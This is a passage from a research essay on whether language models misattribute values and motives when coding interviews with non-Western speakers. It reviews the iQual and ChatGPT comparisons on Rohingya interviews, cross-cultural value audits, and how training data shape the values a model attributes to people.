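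"No ambition" was also the only code on which iQual failed. With p ≈ 0.0006, chance is an unlikely explanation, even across 19 tests. Perhaps it is hard to tell from a few translated words whether a parent has no hopes or just lacks the means to pursue them.

Some of the other failures are harder to interpret. For secular aspirations, the F-test rejected the hypothesis that the errors were unbiased (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹), but the refugee coefficient wasn't significant. One of the clearest effects in that regression was the round of data collection, which isn't a characteristic of the speaker. Interviewers may have asked different questions in that round or recorded the answers differently. So this result doesn't show that ChatGPT misread refugees' secular hopes more often than their hosts'.

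### Three secular hopes for every religious one

Parents' secular aspirations for their children were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, and about three times as common in ChatGPT's. A researcher with only ChatGPT's labels would conclude that these parents' hopes were mostly secular rather than nearly balanced between the two.

A model can produce such a ratio while being right most of the time. Suppose the sociologists find 60 secular and 50 religious aspirations in 1,000 answers. A model finds all of them but wrongly adds 120 secular labels and 10 religious ones, for totals of 180 and 60. The ratio of secular to religious labels rises from 1.2 to 3, although the model is right about the secular code in 88% of answers and about the religious code in 99%.

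This is mainly an error in how often the model uses each label, rather than one that depends on who is speaking. The bias test found no significant evidence of bias in ChatGPT's errors on religious aspirations (p = 0.66).

The tilt toward secular hopes may reflect a secular Western outlook that the model imposed on Muslim parents. Ashwin and colleagues suggest that over-prediction reflects preconceptions from the training data, but the instructions for the two codes could also have produced the tilt. The secular code covers becoming a good person, having good manners, living a healthy life, professional success and having a good family. The religious code covers only explicit goals, such as becoming an Islamic scholar or praying regularly, and excludes anything the child already does. A model that followed both instructions would find more secular hopes than religious ones in almost any set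 of interviews with parents.

The instructions also do not clearly separate ambition from aspiration. They count professional success as a secular aspiration, although wanting a child to become a doctor is supposed to be an ambition. In one interview, a parent hopes their son will memorise the Quran and teach in a madrasa. All three models labelled this a religious aspiration, as instructed, but teaching in a madrasa is as concrete a goal as practising medicine.

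The framework may also be at fault. A Rohingya mother who wants her son to be honest may think of honesty as part of being a good Muslim, even if she doesn't mention God in that answer. Labelling her hope "secular" then attributes to her something she never said. The sociologists had read whole interviews and knew the context, so they may have recognised such cases better, but they still had to code each hope as either religious or secular.

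Two experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could give the same written instructions the models received to people who know the region but haven't seen the sociologists' labels. If these people also found three secular hopes for every religious one, the instructions would be the likely cause. Researchers could also run the same prompts on interviews with devout Christian parents in Texas. A similar surplus of secular hopes there would suggest that the models' unfamiliarity with the Rohingya contributed little to the original result.

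### Small models trained on local coding

iQual starts from the sociologists' labels and trains a separate small model for each code. It turns every answer into numbers, for example by counting words or by using a *sentence embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a sentence. It then tries several standard classifiers, such as logistic regression and random forests, and keeps the combination that best predicts labels it hasn't been trained on. Finally, it applies the chosen model to the interviews that nobody has coded.

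In Cox's Bazar, this extended the coding from 789 interviews to all 2,407. The estimated differences between groups stayed about the same as with the sociologists' labels alone, but their margins of error shrank considerably. Ashwin and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase the coded answers as extra training data, which made almost no difference on average.

Their case for small models is mostly practical. Researchers need a good set of human labels to tell whether a language model's errors are biased, and once they have paid for those labels, they may as well train a small model on them.

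However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the language models, because they had four examples per code while iQual learned from hundreds of coded interviews. A fairer comparison would use a language model trained further on the same labels. Further training on just 600 posts substantially improved GPT-4o's agreement with people about the values in social media posts.

iQual may also have had an advantage in the bias test. Ashwin and colleagues held back 200 interviews from training, but the regressions used 667. At least 467 of those were therefore outside the held-back set, and a model usually makes fewer mistakes on examples it has already learned from. The accuracy and F1 scores don't have this problem, because they come from held-back interviews.

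A more basic limitation is that iQual learns to code as the sociologists do, including any mistakes they make. If they had misread refugees more often than hosts, iQual would have reproduced the error and the test would have shown no bias.

### Newer models

The journal version of the study (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao 2025, *Sociological Methods & Research*) lists Llama 3 among its keywords and still concludes that language models can introduce serious bias. The 2023 version called training a small model "probably preferable" to using a language model, which the 2025 version softens slightly to "may be preferable".

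*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of newer models, though it doesn't test specifically for errors that depend on the speaker. The researchers repeated 37 social science coding tasks with 18 models, then checked whether 2,361 hypotheses, many about differences between groups, had the same result with the models' labels as with human ones. Labels from the most capable models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and those from small models about half the time.

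Most of these errors were failures to detect a real difference, which random mistakes in the models' labels can cause as well as biased ones. The risk varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models when classifying ideology or the framing of an issue. Attributing values seems closer to classifying ideology or framing than to detecting humour. The risk was unrelated to how well human coders agreed with one another, so high agreement within a panel doesn't show that a model's labels will support the right conclusion.

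Other studies have found that models code well, including outside the West. A World Bank presentation reports that models classified Zambian workers' occupations and industries more accurately than the human enumerators, at every level of detail. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reports that models often match or beat crowd workers on relatively objective tasks, such as finding names in a text. In these tasks, the answer depends little on the speaker's motives.

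*Using large language models for narrative analysis* is more relevant to motives. Researchers from the University of Southampton and Ipsos UK compared how humans, Claude and GPT-o1 analysed 138 stories by people aged 13 to 25. The models largely reproduced the human findings and added some of their own. But the stories were about social media, identity and food choices, which probably feature heavily in the models' training data.

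### Interviews in western Kenya

GPT-4o did less well on interviews from rural western Kenya about how the pandemic had affected the sexual and reproductive health of teenage girls and young women. In *Evaluation of large language models within GenAI in qualitative research* (October 2025), two investigators compared its analysis with an earlier human one. They didn't disagree with the sub-themes it found but thought some were too minor to count as themes.

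The quotations were a bigger problem. GPT-4o did not reliably choose passages that supported its themes, and it sometimes altered them. In some cases it changed a single word, and in others it cut or combined text in ways that changed the meaning. Readers will look at the quotation to check whether a girl acted out of fear or duty, so altering it removes their best protection against a wrong label.

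The model's output also listed possible biases, mainly from its training data and its lack of cultural understanding. This is weak evidence that it had detected any bias, since the same warning appears in many articles about AI.

The Kenyan study compared whole analyses, so it provides little evidence about whether the errors depended on the speaker. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the study by the company OwnYourAI, suggests that they did. It reports that GPT-4o was worse at judging sentiment in the men's transcripts because their language was more complex. If so, a comparison of men's and women's feelings based on GPT-4o's labels could be misleading. But a company's second-hand summary is weak evidence, and the men may have been talking about different things than the women.

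Similar comparisons suggest that models find topics more easily than motives. In *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses*, a model coded interviews with Ugandan women who had lived with obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury. Its codes were much like those of human researchers, but its themes and quotations were weaker. In *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey about End-of-Life Care Choices*, GPT-4o mostly summarised what people had said, without suggesting why. It missed a theme that human analysts found, which was that some caregivers felt a duty to choose life-extending treatment. If that duty is stronger in some communities, leaving it out would distort a comparison between them, even if the model overlooked it equally often everywhere.

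### How many human labels?

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce wrong conclusions. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%. Mixing human and model labels without statistical correction led to false positives 30–40% of the time, even with far more data.

Correction methods use interviews coded by people to estimate the model's errors, then adjust the results for the remaining interviews. They reduced false positives to the expected level, but some increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Which error is worse depends on the purpose. A charity deciding whether refugee families need a separate school programme might prefer a false alarm to missing a real need, while a researcher claiming that two peoples hold different values should worry more about reporting a false difference.

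## A model's own values, its picture of a people and its reading of a person

Most published evidence that language models have a "Western bias" comes from studies of the advice they give, their answers to questionnaires and their guesses about what people in a country believe, rather than from tests in which they read interviews. A model that urges a Chinese user to put his own wishes first may still read a Chinese interview correctly.

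### Three questions about the father

Suppose the father who bought the flat asks a model whether he should put off his dental work to live near a good school. The answer shows the model's *endorsement*, the values it expresses when it gives advice or completes a questionnaire. If a researcher asks how much the average person in China cares about tradition, the model gives a *group estimate*. The model attributes values to a person only when the researcher gives it the transcript and asks which values the father holds.

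A model can go wrong on any one of these and do well on the others, as three invented models show:

| Model | Advice to the father | Estimate for China | Label for his story |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | See the dentist first, because his own health matters too | Tradition low, as in the Chinese surveys | Benevolence, like the local coders |
| B | Buy the flat, as most parents he knows would advise | Tradition first | Benevolence |
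| C | Buy the flat | Tradition low | Tradition |

An audit of advice would flag only model A, and a comparison with national surveys would flag only model B. A researcher who chose a model based on those two tests would pick model C, the only one that misreads the interview.

Some researchers build the distinction into their prompts. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses separate prompts to elicit a model's default judgement, its account of the values widely shared in a given culture, and its simulation of one respondent with a given demographic profile. The simulation is an estimate for a smaller group rather than value attribution. Although it concerns a single person, that person hasn't said anything.

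Some evidence suggests that the values a model endorses differ in practice from its estimates of a group's values. Tao and colleagues found in 2024 that asking models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's survey results for 71–81% of 107 countries, according to *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025). The instruction didn't help for the remaining countries. Where it did help, the models' default answers were a poor guide to what they could estimate about the population.

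### Advice for users in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) is the broadest recent test of which values models endorse when they give advice. Jeripity Venkata gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, the user's family is planning the user's marriage to someone the user has no feelings for. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home.

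Jeripity Venkata gave each model every dilemma in three forms for each of nine countries: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The baseline was the United States, for which the dilemmas were in English with no sentence about the country. The models gave 840 answers. Two other models scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the average of their scores with a benchmark for the country from the World Values Survey.

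The advice was more individualist than the benchmark by an average of 0.76 points. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. The table shows six of the ten countries. The figures for Russia and China, and all the average scores, are derived from the audit's detailed tables.

| Country | Average score of the advice | Gap from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | +1.85 |
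| Russia | 3.96 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | +1.15 |
| India | 3.04 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | +0.68 |
| Japan | 3.68 | −0.43 |

Jeripity Venkata names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, though Russia and China both have larger gaps than India. He attributes the Japanese result to an outdated stereotype that leads the models to treat Japanese users as more group-oriented than modern Japanese people are.

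Unfortunately, the benchmark has a serious error. For eight of the ten dilemmas, the survey question cited isn't about the subject Jeripity Venkata assigns to it, as the questionnaire of the World Values Survey makes clear:

| Dilemmas | Intended subject | What the cited question asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Career against parents' wishes, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor | Deference to authority | Confidence in the government |
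| A woman's career after marriage | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Attitudes to divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing |
| Eldest child abroad, reporting a relative | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Therapy against the family's wishes, religious event against career | Religion | Importance of religion |

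The benchmark values look strange for the intended subjects. On "gender roles", for example, Germany comes out as less individualist than Nigeria, a result that would be much easier to believe for trust in universities. The arithmetic is also doubtful. Applying the audit's formula to the American answers on confidence in government published by the World Values Survey (2024) gives about 3.6, but the audit uses 4.10.

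So the gaps for particular countries can't be trusted, including the large one for Nigeria and the reversal for Japan. The advice to Japanese users scored 3.68, on the individualist side of the scale. It counts as too collectivist only because Japan's benchmark is the maximum of 5 for four of the dilemmas, two of which are benchmarked on the question about respect for authority. Nigeria's gap is also unreliable because its local language in the study was English, so a third of its answers were to prompts with no hint of Nigeria.

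The scores themselves don't depend on the benchmark, and they averaged about 3.8, clearly above the midpoint of 3. This suggests an individualist tilt, but the dilemmas may have encouraged it. The student whose parents chose the degree hates it "deeply", and the newly married woman doesn't want to give up her career, so an adviser who sides with the person asking will sound individualist in both cases. A fairer set would also include a woman who wants the arranged marriage while her friends tell her to refuse.

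Naming the user's country changed the advice for most countries. When a Mandarin prompt added "I am from China", the average score fell from 3.95 to 3.50. It fell from 4.05 to 3.52 for Mexico and from 3.90 to 3.63 for Japan, but barely changed for Germany and rose for Brazil. Naming Nigeria in an English prompt lowered the score by 0.4. The models apparently adjust to what they are told about the user, at least for some countries.

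Language had smaller effects, which differed between models. With the country named in both versions, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more individualist, which wasn't statistically significant. Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 responds to the stated country whatever the language, but its shift is too close to Gemini's to support a sharp contrast between the two models. After a standard correction for three tests, Gemini's effect would no longer be significant and Claude's would be borderline. Machine translation may also have changed the tone of the dilemmas, and no native speakers checked the scores.

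Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a model's civic and moral judgements in several languages with surveys of the corresponding populations. The answers varied with the language but still matched people in WEIRD countries best. Writing to a model in Arabic therefore doesn't guarantee moral judgements typical of Arabic speakers.

### Schwartz's questionnaire for three chatbots

Researchers can also measure endorsement by giving a model a questionnaire designed for people. Models answer these fairly consistently. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* gave Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire to four older models ten times each and found good reliability. But a comparison of a Chinese model with two American ones shows that the meaning of consistent answers can still be unclear.

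Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave a 40-item version to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1. He expected DeepSeek, which he describes as trained mainly on Chinese-language data, to rate self-transcendence higher and self-enhancement lower than the other two. All three models rated self-transcendence highly, and DeepSeek showed no special preference for it, but DeepSeek did rate self-enhancement lower than the others.

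The size of that difference is very uncertain. Measured against each model's ratings of openness values, DeepSeek's odds of giving a higher rating to a self-enhancement item were lower than Gemini's by a factor of about eight, but the 95% interval runs from 1.1 (almost no difference) to almost 200.

DeepSeek's explanations also suggest that the cause may not be cultural. It attributed its low ratings partly to having, as an AI, no personal goals or wish to impress anyone. Gemini made a similar remark about impressing others but still chose "a little like me", on the grounds that its developers and users evaluate its performance. So the two models may differ mostly in how they handle a question about ambition that doesn't really apply to them. Segerer acknowledges this possibility but also calls the result consistent with collectivist culture.

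None of this shows how DeepSeek would interpret the father's motivations, because a model could produce answers that deny having ambitions and still be good at recognising his.

### Guessing the morals of 48 countries

Models' estimates about groups are easier to check than their advice, because a survey can supply the answer. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared models' estimates for 48 countries with the answers of 90,802 people.

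The survey covers six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewards in line with merit), loyalty, authority and purity. These come from moral foundations theory rather than from Schwartz, so the results apply only loosely to his ten values. People rated statements from 1 to 5, and the models estimated how the average person in each country would rate them. The models tested are all old by now. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the main tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with ten repetitions of each question, and that similar tests used Llama models and Gemini Pro.

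To measure the total error for a country, the researchers used the Euclidean distance between the two sets of averages:

distance = √(sum over the six values of (model's estimate − survey average)²)

If a model is 0.5 points off on purity and exactly right on the other five values, the distance is 0.5, and if it is 0.5 points off on all six, the distance is about 1.2. Squaring removes the sign, so a model that overestimates every value gets the same distance as one that underestimates every value by the same amount. The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, but only the errors on individual values show whether the models guessed too high or too low.

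The preprint *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* reports that the GPT models especially overestimated care and underestimated purity. Across all six values, they tended to overestimate the moral concerns of people in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia. They underestimated the moral concerns that people reported in non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

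The language of the questions doesn't seem to explain this. Zewail and colleagues surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The same pattern appeared in a dataset from 63 countries based on a different theory, which treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate.

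Two features of the human data could exaggerate the errors. The main sample was recruited online, so it may contain too many educated and globally connected people, even after weighting for age and sex. More importantly, scalar invariance may fail here too. If Nigerians gave higher ratings to almost any statement, a model that correctly ranked their moral values would still appear to underestimate all of them. This explains less well why the models overestimated care and underestimated purity, since a general habit of giving high ratings should raise the ratings of both.

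Newer tests with more models have also found a regional gap. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared 20 models with the World Values Survey on 19 moral topics in 55 countries. The best models' answers correlated with the survey at about 0.90, but the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the ratings, so a model that rated everything one point too low could still score a perfect 1. This makes the regional gap harder to explain by a general tendency to give high or low ratings.

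### Projection and stereotyping

Both kinds of evidence matter for coding if these errors affect how the model reads individuals, either because it projects its own values onto them or because it stereotypes them based on its picture of their group. A reader can stereotype someone even when the belief about the group is true. Even if most fathers in the city did buy flats out of respect for custom, a reader who assumed this about one father, despite what he said, would be stereotyping him.

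When a Western-trained model interprets a Chinese speaker, projection and stereotyping usually lead to opposite errors. A model that projects the individualism of its advice onto the father will make him look more individualist than he is. It might label the purchase Achievement, as a step in his own plan to get ahead, or Self-direction, because he decided for himself how to spend his money. A model that stereotypes him will make him look more traditional than he is. It will give too much weight to his remark about his parents and label the purchase Tradition or Conformity, even if the rest of the interview is about how much he loves his child.

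This prediction depends on which measure of the model's values we trust. In the audit of advice, one of the scoring models rated personal autonomy at about 4.6 out of 5, so projection should produce individualist readings. But on Schwartz's questionnaire, the models rated benevolence and universalism especially high. A model that projects those values will see too much kindness in the father, and that error is hard to detect when kindness is also the most natural reading.

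Zewail and colleagues call their finding "moral stereotyping", but part of it looks more like projection in the sense used here. The familiar Western stereotype of Morocco or Indonesia is a religious society with strict ideas about purity. A model that relied on this stereotype should have overestimated how much people there care about purity, but the GPT models underestimated it. They seem to have projected Westerners' low concern for purity onto people elsewhere.

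Experiments suggest that people project more onto someone who seems similar to them and stereotype more when the person seems different. If models do the same, deleting the speaker's country from a transcript might lead a model to project its own values onto the speaker instead of stereotyping them, so its reading still would not be neutral.

### Changing the speaker's country

A researcher can separate the two errors by giving a model the same transcript several times and changing only the country. For the father, this means removing the name of his city and any other clues to his country, then saying that he lives in China, saying that he lives in Germany, or leaving the country unstated. Coders who know the places read the same versions, because a country can be a legitimate clue. For example, a flat near a good school means more where schools admit pupils by address.

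Suppose that the model and the coders label the father's story Tradition this often:

| Version | Model | Coders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 15% | 25% | −10 points |
| China | 40% | 30% | +10 points |

The information that he is Chinese makes Tradition five points more likely for the coders and 25 points more likely for the model. The extra 20 points are a sign of stereotyping. The −10 in the first row can't be a stereotype about China, because the model wasn't told where he lived. Projection is one explanation. The differences average zero across the two versions, so a study that pooled them would report that the model uses Tradition exactly as often as the coders do.

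The first row alone doesn't prove projection, because a model may use a label too rarely, as models did with Tradition in the Russian texts. To show projection, researchers would have to run several models whose own values differ and check whether the models that give the most individualist advice also give the most individualist readings. They would also need to repeat each version many times, since a model's labels can change between runs.

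Tradition ranks low in the Chinese surveys, which provides a rough check on the second row. If a model moves Tradition to the top when the word "China" appears, its ranking isn't based on what Chinese respondents reported.

No one appears to have published this test using interview transcripts and Schwartz's values. Two studies come close, one using short statements about success and failure and the other using photographs.

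Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, changed the name and nationality of a person who succeeds or fails at something, such as winning a national mathematics competition. Three models then chose between effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck as the explanation. The score is:

d = (probability of effort + probability of ability) − (probability of difficulty + probability of luck)

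If a model gives effort 0.5, ability 0.3, difficulty 0.15 and luck 0.05, d is 0.6, meaning it mostly credits or blames the person. The explanations varied with nationality, but the largest differences were between men and women. The models often blamed Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people for their own failures, a group that includes both Western and non-Western nationalities.

Raj and colleagues conclude that models give marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure. Some of their results don't fit this conclusion well. For example, the models mostly attributed White men's outcomes to external causes, and they used internal causes more for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups. The experiment does show that a name and a nationality can change how a model explains an identical event. But effort and luck are causes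 of success, and attributing the father's success to his effort doesn't explain what he valued enough to make that effort.

In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) showed models sets of images that place the same person in different religious, national and economic settings, and asked the models to name the person's moral, ethical and political values. The main comparison covered six models that anyone can download. Another model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, refused to answer in more than 90% of cases, which is arguably the best response to such a question.

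Three of the six models, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, named substantially different kinds of values depending on the setting. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, named values related to care most often when the person was in a Christian church. It named relatively more values related to loyalty and sanctity when the person was in a Hindu temple or a Shinto shrine. Molmo and LLaVA named much the same mix of values in every setting, even though they recognised the setting more than half the time.

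LLaVA's results also show why repeated runs matter. The specific values it named changed more from setting to setting than those of most other models, but Howard and colleagues found that variation in its answers within a single setting accounted for at least 98% of this apparent effect of culture. For Qwen2.5-VL, such variation accounted for almost none of the change.

Howard and colleagues then checked whether the changes matched real differences between groups in two large surveys, using only the three moral values on which the surveys agreed. Several models made the same three errors. One error reversed the relation between economic status and respect for authority, and the other two concerned people depicted as Middle Eastern. For nationality, the match with the surveys depended mainly on text rather than on the image. This gives reason to suspect that a line of text naming the father's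 country could be enough to change a model's reading.

Even a perfect match with the surveys wouldn't make these attributions accurate, because the images all show the same person, whose values can't differ from one image to the next. The models had only appearance and setting to go on, so they could refuse, guess or rely on generalizations about the group. An interview gives a model much better evidence. The father explains what he gave up and mentions what his parents did, and a good reader would give those words more weight than his nationality. No one has yet tested whether current models do so.

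## How training data shape the values a model attributes

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, describes how much weight a reader should give to the father's nationality and how much to his words:

probability of a value, given his words ∝ prior × likelihood

The *prior* is the probability that a speaker like him holds the value, before he has said anything. The *likelihood* is the probability that he would say these words if he held it. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results need scaling to add up to 1.

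### Two numbers for the father

Suppose that only Benevolence or Security could have made him buy the flat. A model starts with equal priors. From its training, it expects 20% of parents moved by Benevolence to tell the story as he does, and 30% of those moved by Security. Benevolence scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and Security 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so Security gets 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 0.60. Different training could reverse the label in two ways:

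| What the model has learned | Priors (Benevolence, Security) | Likelihoods (Benevolence, Security) | Probability of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Another view of Chinese fathers | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.39 |
| Another view of what his words mean | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.15 | 0.33 |

Training can give a model wrong ideas about a people or about what their words mean. A single wrong label isn't enough to tell which kind of error caused it.

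A longer interview helps to distinguish false beliefs about a people from misunderstandings of what they say. Suppose a father makes three separate remarks, each 1.5 times as likely from a Security parent as from a Benevolence parent. If the prior probability of Security is 0.3, it rises to 0.39 after one remark and 0.59 after three, so his words gradually outweigh the prior. A mistake about meaning, however, grows with each remark. If each remark is really only half as likely from a Security parent, then starting from equal priors, the correct probability of Security after three remarks is 0.11, but a model that uses 1.5 reaches 0.77. False beliefs about a people should therefore do the most damage in short survey answers, while misunderstood words should do the most in two-hour interviews.

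This formula is an idealisation, because a language model doesn't look up two numbers and multiply them, the father may hold both values, and the remarks in an interview are never fully separate. The likelihood also depends on where he lives and how schools there admit pupils. But the formula helps distinguish the ways training could affect a label.

### The mix of languages

Developers publish few figures on the languages in their training data. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, note that OpenAI disclosed little about the training data for its models after GPT-3. Meta has been somewhat more open. According to Kim and Baek (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*, just over 5% of Llama 3's training data was non-English, covering more than 30 languages.

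A small share of the training data can still be a lot of text. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so 5% is 750 billion, more than a third of the total for its predecessor, Llama 2. Split equally among 30 languages, that would be 25 billion tokens each, though the real split is surely very unequal.

*Which Humans?*, a 2023 paper by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, is the best-known early argument that models resemble Western populations. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) cite it among several studies that found WEIRD values in models' answers. They note that nearly all of this evidence came from English prompts, which could themselves have skewed the answers.

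Kim and Baek compared models whose training data were better documented. They asked each model 209 World Values Survey questions, naming one of 55 countries in each prompt, and correlated the model's expected answers with those of the country's population. Most models matched Western countries best. The Yi models, trained on large amounts of both English and Chinese text, matched non-Western countries significantly better than the others did. Llama 3 matched Asian countries better than Llama 2 did.

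This fits the idea that more multilingual text gives a model better beliefs about more peoples, but doesn't establish it, because Llama 3 also learned from more than seven times as much text as Llama 2. Phi-3, with only 3.8 billion parameters, matched the surveys better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, although Phi-3's developers relied on synthetic text, which Kim and Baek guess came from larger models. None of the comparisons here isolates the effect of language, which would require training two copies of a model on corpora that differ only in their mix of languages.

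Larger models also did better in Kim and Baek's tests, but size alone isn't enough. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* correlated models' moral judgements about named countries with the same survey. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, reached a correlation of 0.44, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, reached 0.04 and an older Qwen model with 72 billion scored −0.08. GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, scored 0.21, higher than both of the large models.

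Kim and Baek's examples include mistakes that could act as false priors when a model infers people's motives. Asked whether people in Japan believe in heaven, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 gave "yes" a probability of 85%, while 68% of Japanese respondents said no. A model that overestimates belief in heaven this much might infer religious motives too readily from Japanese interviews, though a survey comparison can't show whether it does.

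### Who wrote the text

Two texts in the same language can portray Chinese fathers very differently. Much of the English text about them presumably comes from foreign reporters, economists and business-guide writers, who have reason to emphasize what would surprise their readers. They may therefore give more space to ancestral customs than to everyday problems such as toothache. A model trained on such text would have too high a prior for Tradition, which Chinese survey respondents rank low.

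That is plausible but still a conjecture. Testing it would require sorting training text by where its authors come from, then training otherwise identical models on each part.

Text in a people's own language doesn't always come from ordinary people either. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* on a study in *Nature* that found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media enter training data and can influence what models say about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The questions were about China and didn't ask the models to interpret what Chinese people said, so any effect on value attribution is again a guess. Official media probably give more room to patriotism and social stability than fathers do when they talk about their children's schools. If so, more Chinese text in the training data would improve a model's knowledge of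 the language without giving it an accurate picture of the people who speak it.

### Definitions and translations

A model also has to learn what Schwartz means by words such as "security", and it presumably learns this mostly from psychology written in English. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that models represent the same concept in different languages with largely the same neurons, in a space centred on English. If that holds for values, a model might use the English textbook meaning even when the prompt is entirely in Chinese. Chinese respondents, however, placed both kinds of security closer to Universalism than the textbook does.

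None of the ten value definitions seems to have failed completely in Russian. Chetvergov and colleagues report that, for each value, at least one of two annotators agreed with the models' label on between 88% and 99% of the Russian texts. But the researchers had selected texts that two models labelled alike and with high scores, so the test may have excluded passages whose meaning differs between English and Russian psychology.

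Models also tend to agree about a person's values. When Koo and colleagues had 12 models rate the ten values in 245 conversations, the rank correlation between the models' overall profiles of a person averaged 0.81. The models seem to connect words with values in similar ways, either because they learned from similar texts or because the conversations were clear. If similar texts are the cause, the models would share mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that their reading is right.

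Translation can change what a model is asked. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compared how seven models rated humans and AI systems on several qualities. In English, the models rated humans as clearly more perceptive about emotions than AI systems, but in Chinese they rated the two about the same. This difference may come from the translation rather than from culture, because the Chinese phrase, *shàn jiě rén yì*, is more about consideration for others than about sensitivity to their emotions.

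The same kind of mistranslation in an interview could change the value label a speaker receives. If a woman praises her husband as *shàn jiě rén yì* and the translator writes "perceptive", the English transcript loses some of the evidence that she values Benevolence.

Translation doesn't always do measurable harm. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people in 14 language groups to write the moral of plot summaries taken from Wikipedia. Two readers' morals were about as similar when they read a machine translation as when they read the story in its original language. However, the study measured similarity with sentence embeddings, which capture the gist of a text. That suits the moral of a whole novel, but it could miss a one-word change that determines which of two neighbouring values applies.

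### Raters and rules

Post-training ratings, and any written rules developers add, could also affect how a model labels people's motives. If raters find ambition distasteful, the model could learn to avoid mentioning ambition, even when describing someone who is plainly ambitious.

Tao and colleagues saw a possible effect of human ratings in five of OpenAI's models. GPT-3 was close to the world average on a scale from traditional to secular values. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained using such ratings, was much more secular, and GPT-4 was again near the average. They suggest that the raters' culture caused the first shift and that a new system of rules in GPT-4 may have offset it, but they call this speculation, and the models also differed in their pretraining.

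Comparing a model before and after post-training is more informative, since both versions learned from the same text beforehand. Kim and Baek found that the chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi matched World Values Survey data for various countries much better than the versions without post-training. Part of the gain may just come from chat models being better at answering multiple-choice questions.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, made similar comparisons as part of a study of 106 models, using the values the models themselves expressed. Post-training made each model's answers less varied and shifted their average, but the direction of this shift depended on the model family. Qwen's answers moved almost straight towards the average of the human respondents, while those of early Llama models moved in a quite different direction. Researchers therefore cannot correct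 for post-training by subtracting the same effect from every model.

Zhang and colleagues also report that for 11 of 21 representative models, the answers varied less than those of any national population, which they interpret as a sign of a hardened core of values. This result is less striking than it sounds because they compared many answers from one model with answers from many different people. If one person took the same survey repeatedly, their answers would also vary less than a country's.

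Neither study measured how post-training affects which values a model attributes to people. Kostina and colleagues suspected that some values sound more pleasant than others in the training data, and that models might therefore attribute the pleasant ones too often. They instructed the models to stay objective to reduce this bias. The results were mixed, but one sentence in a prompt may be too weak to counter the effects of training.

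### Explaining behaviour in Chinese and in English

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) came closer to studying value attribution, because in one of its tests, models had to explain why other people did things. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure. GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, read short stories about people's behaviour and rated how much personality or circumstances had caused it. Each model did every task 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese.

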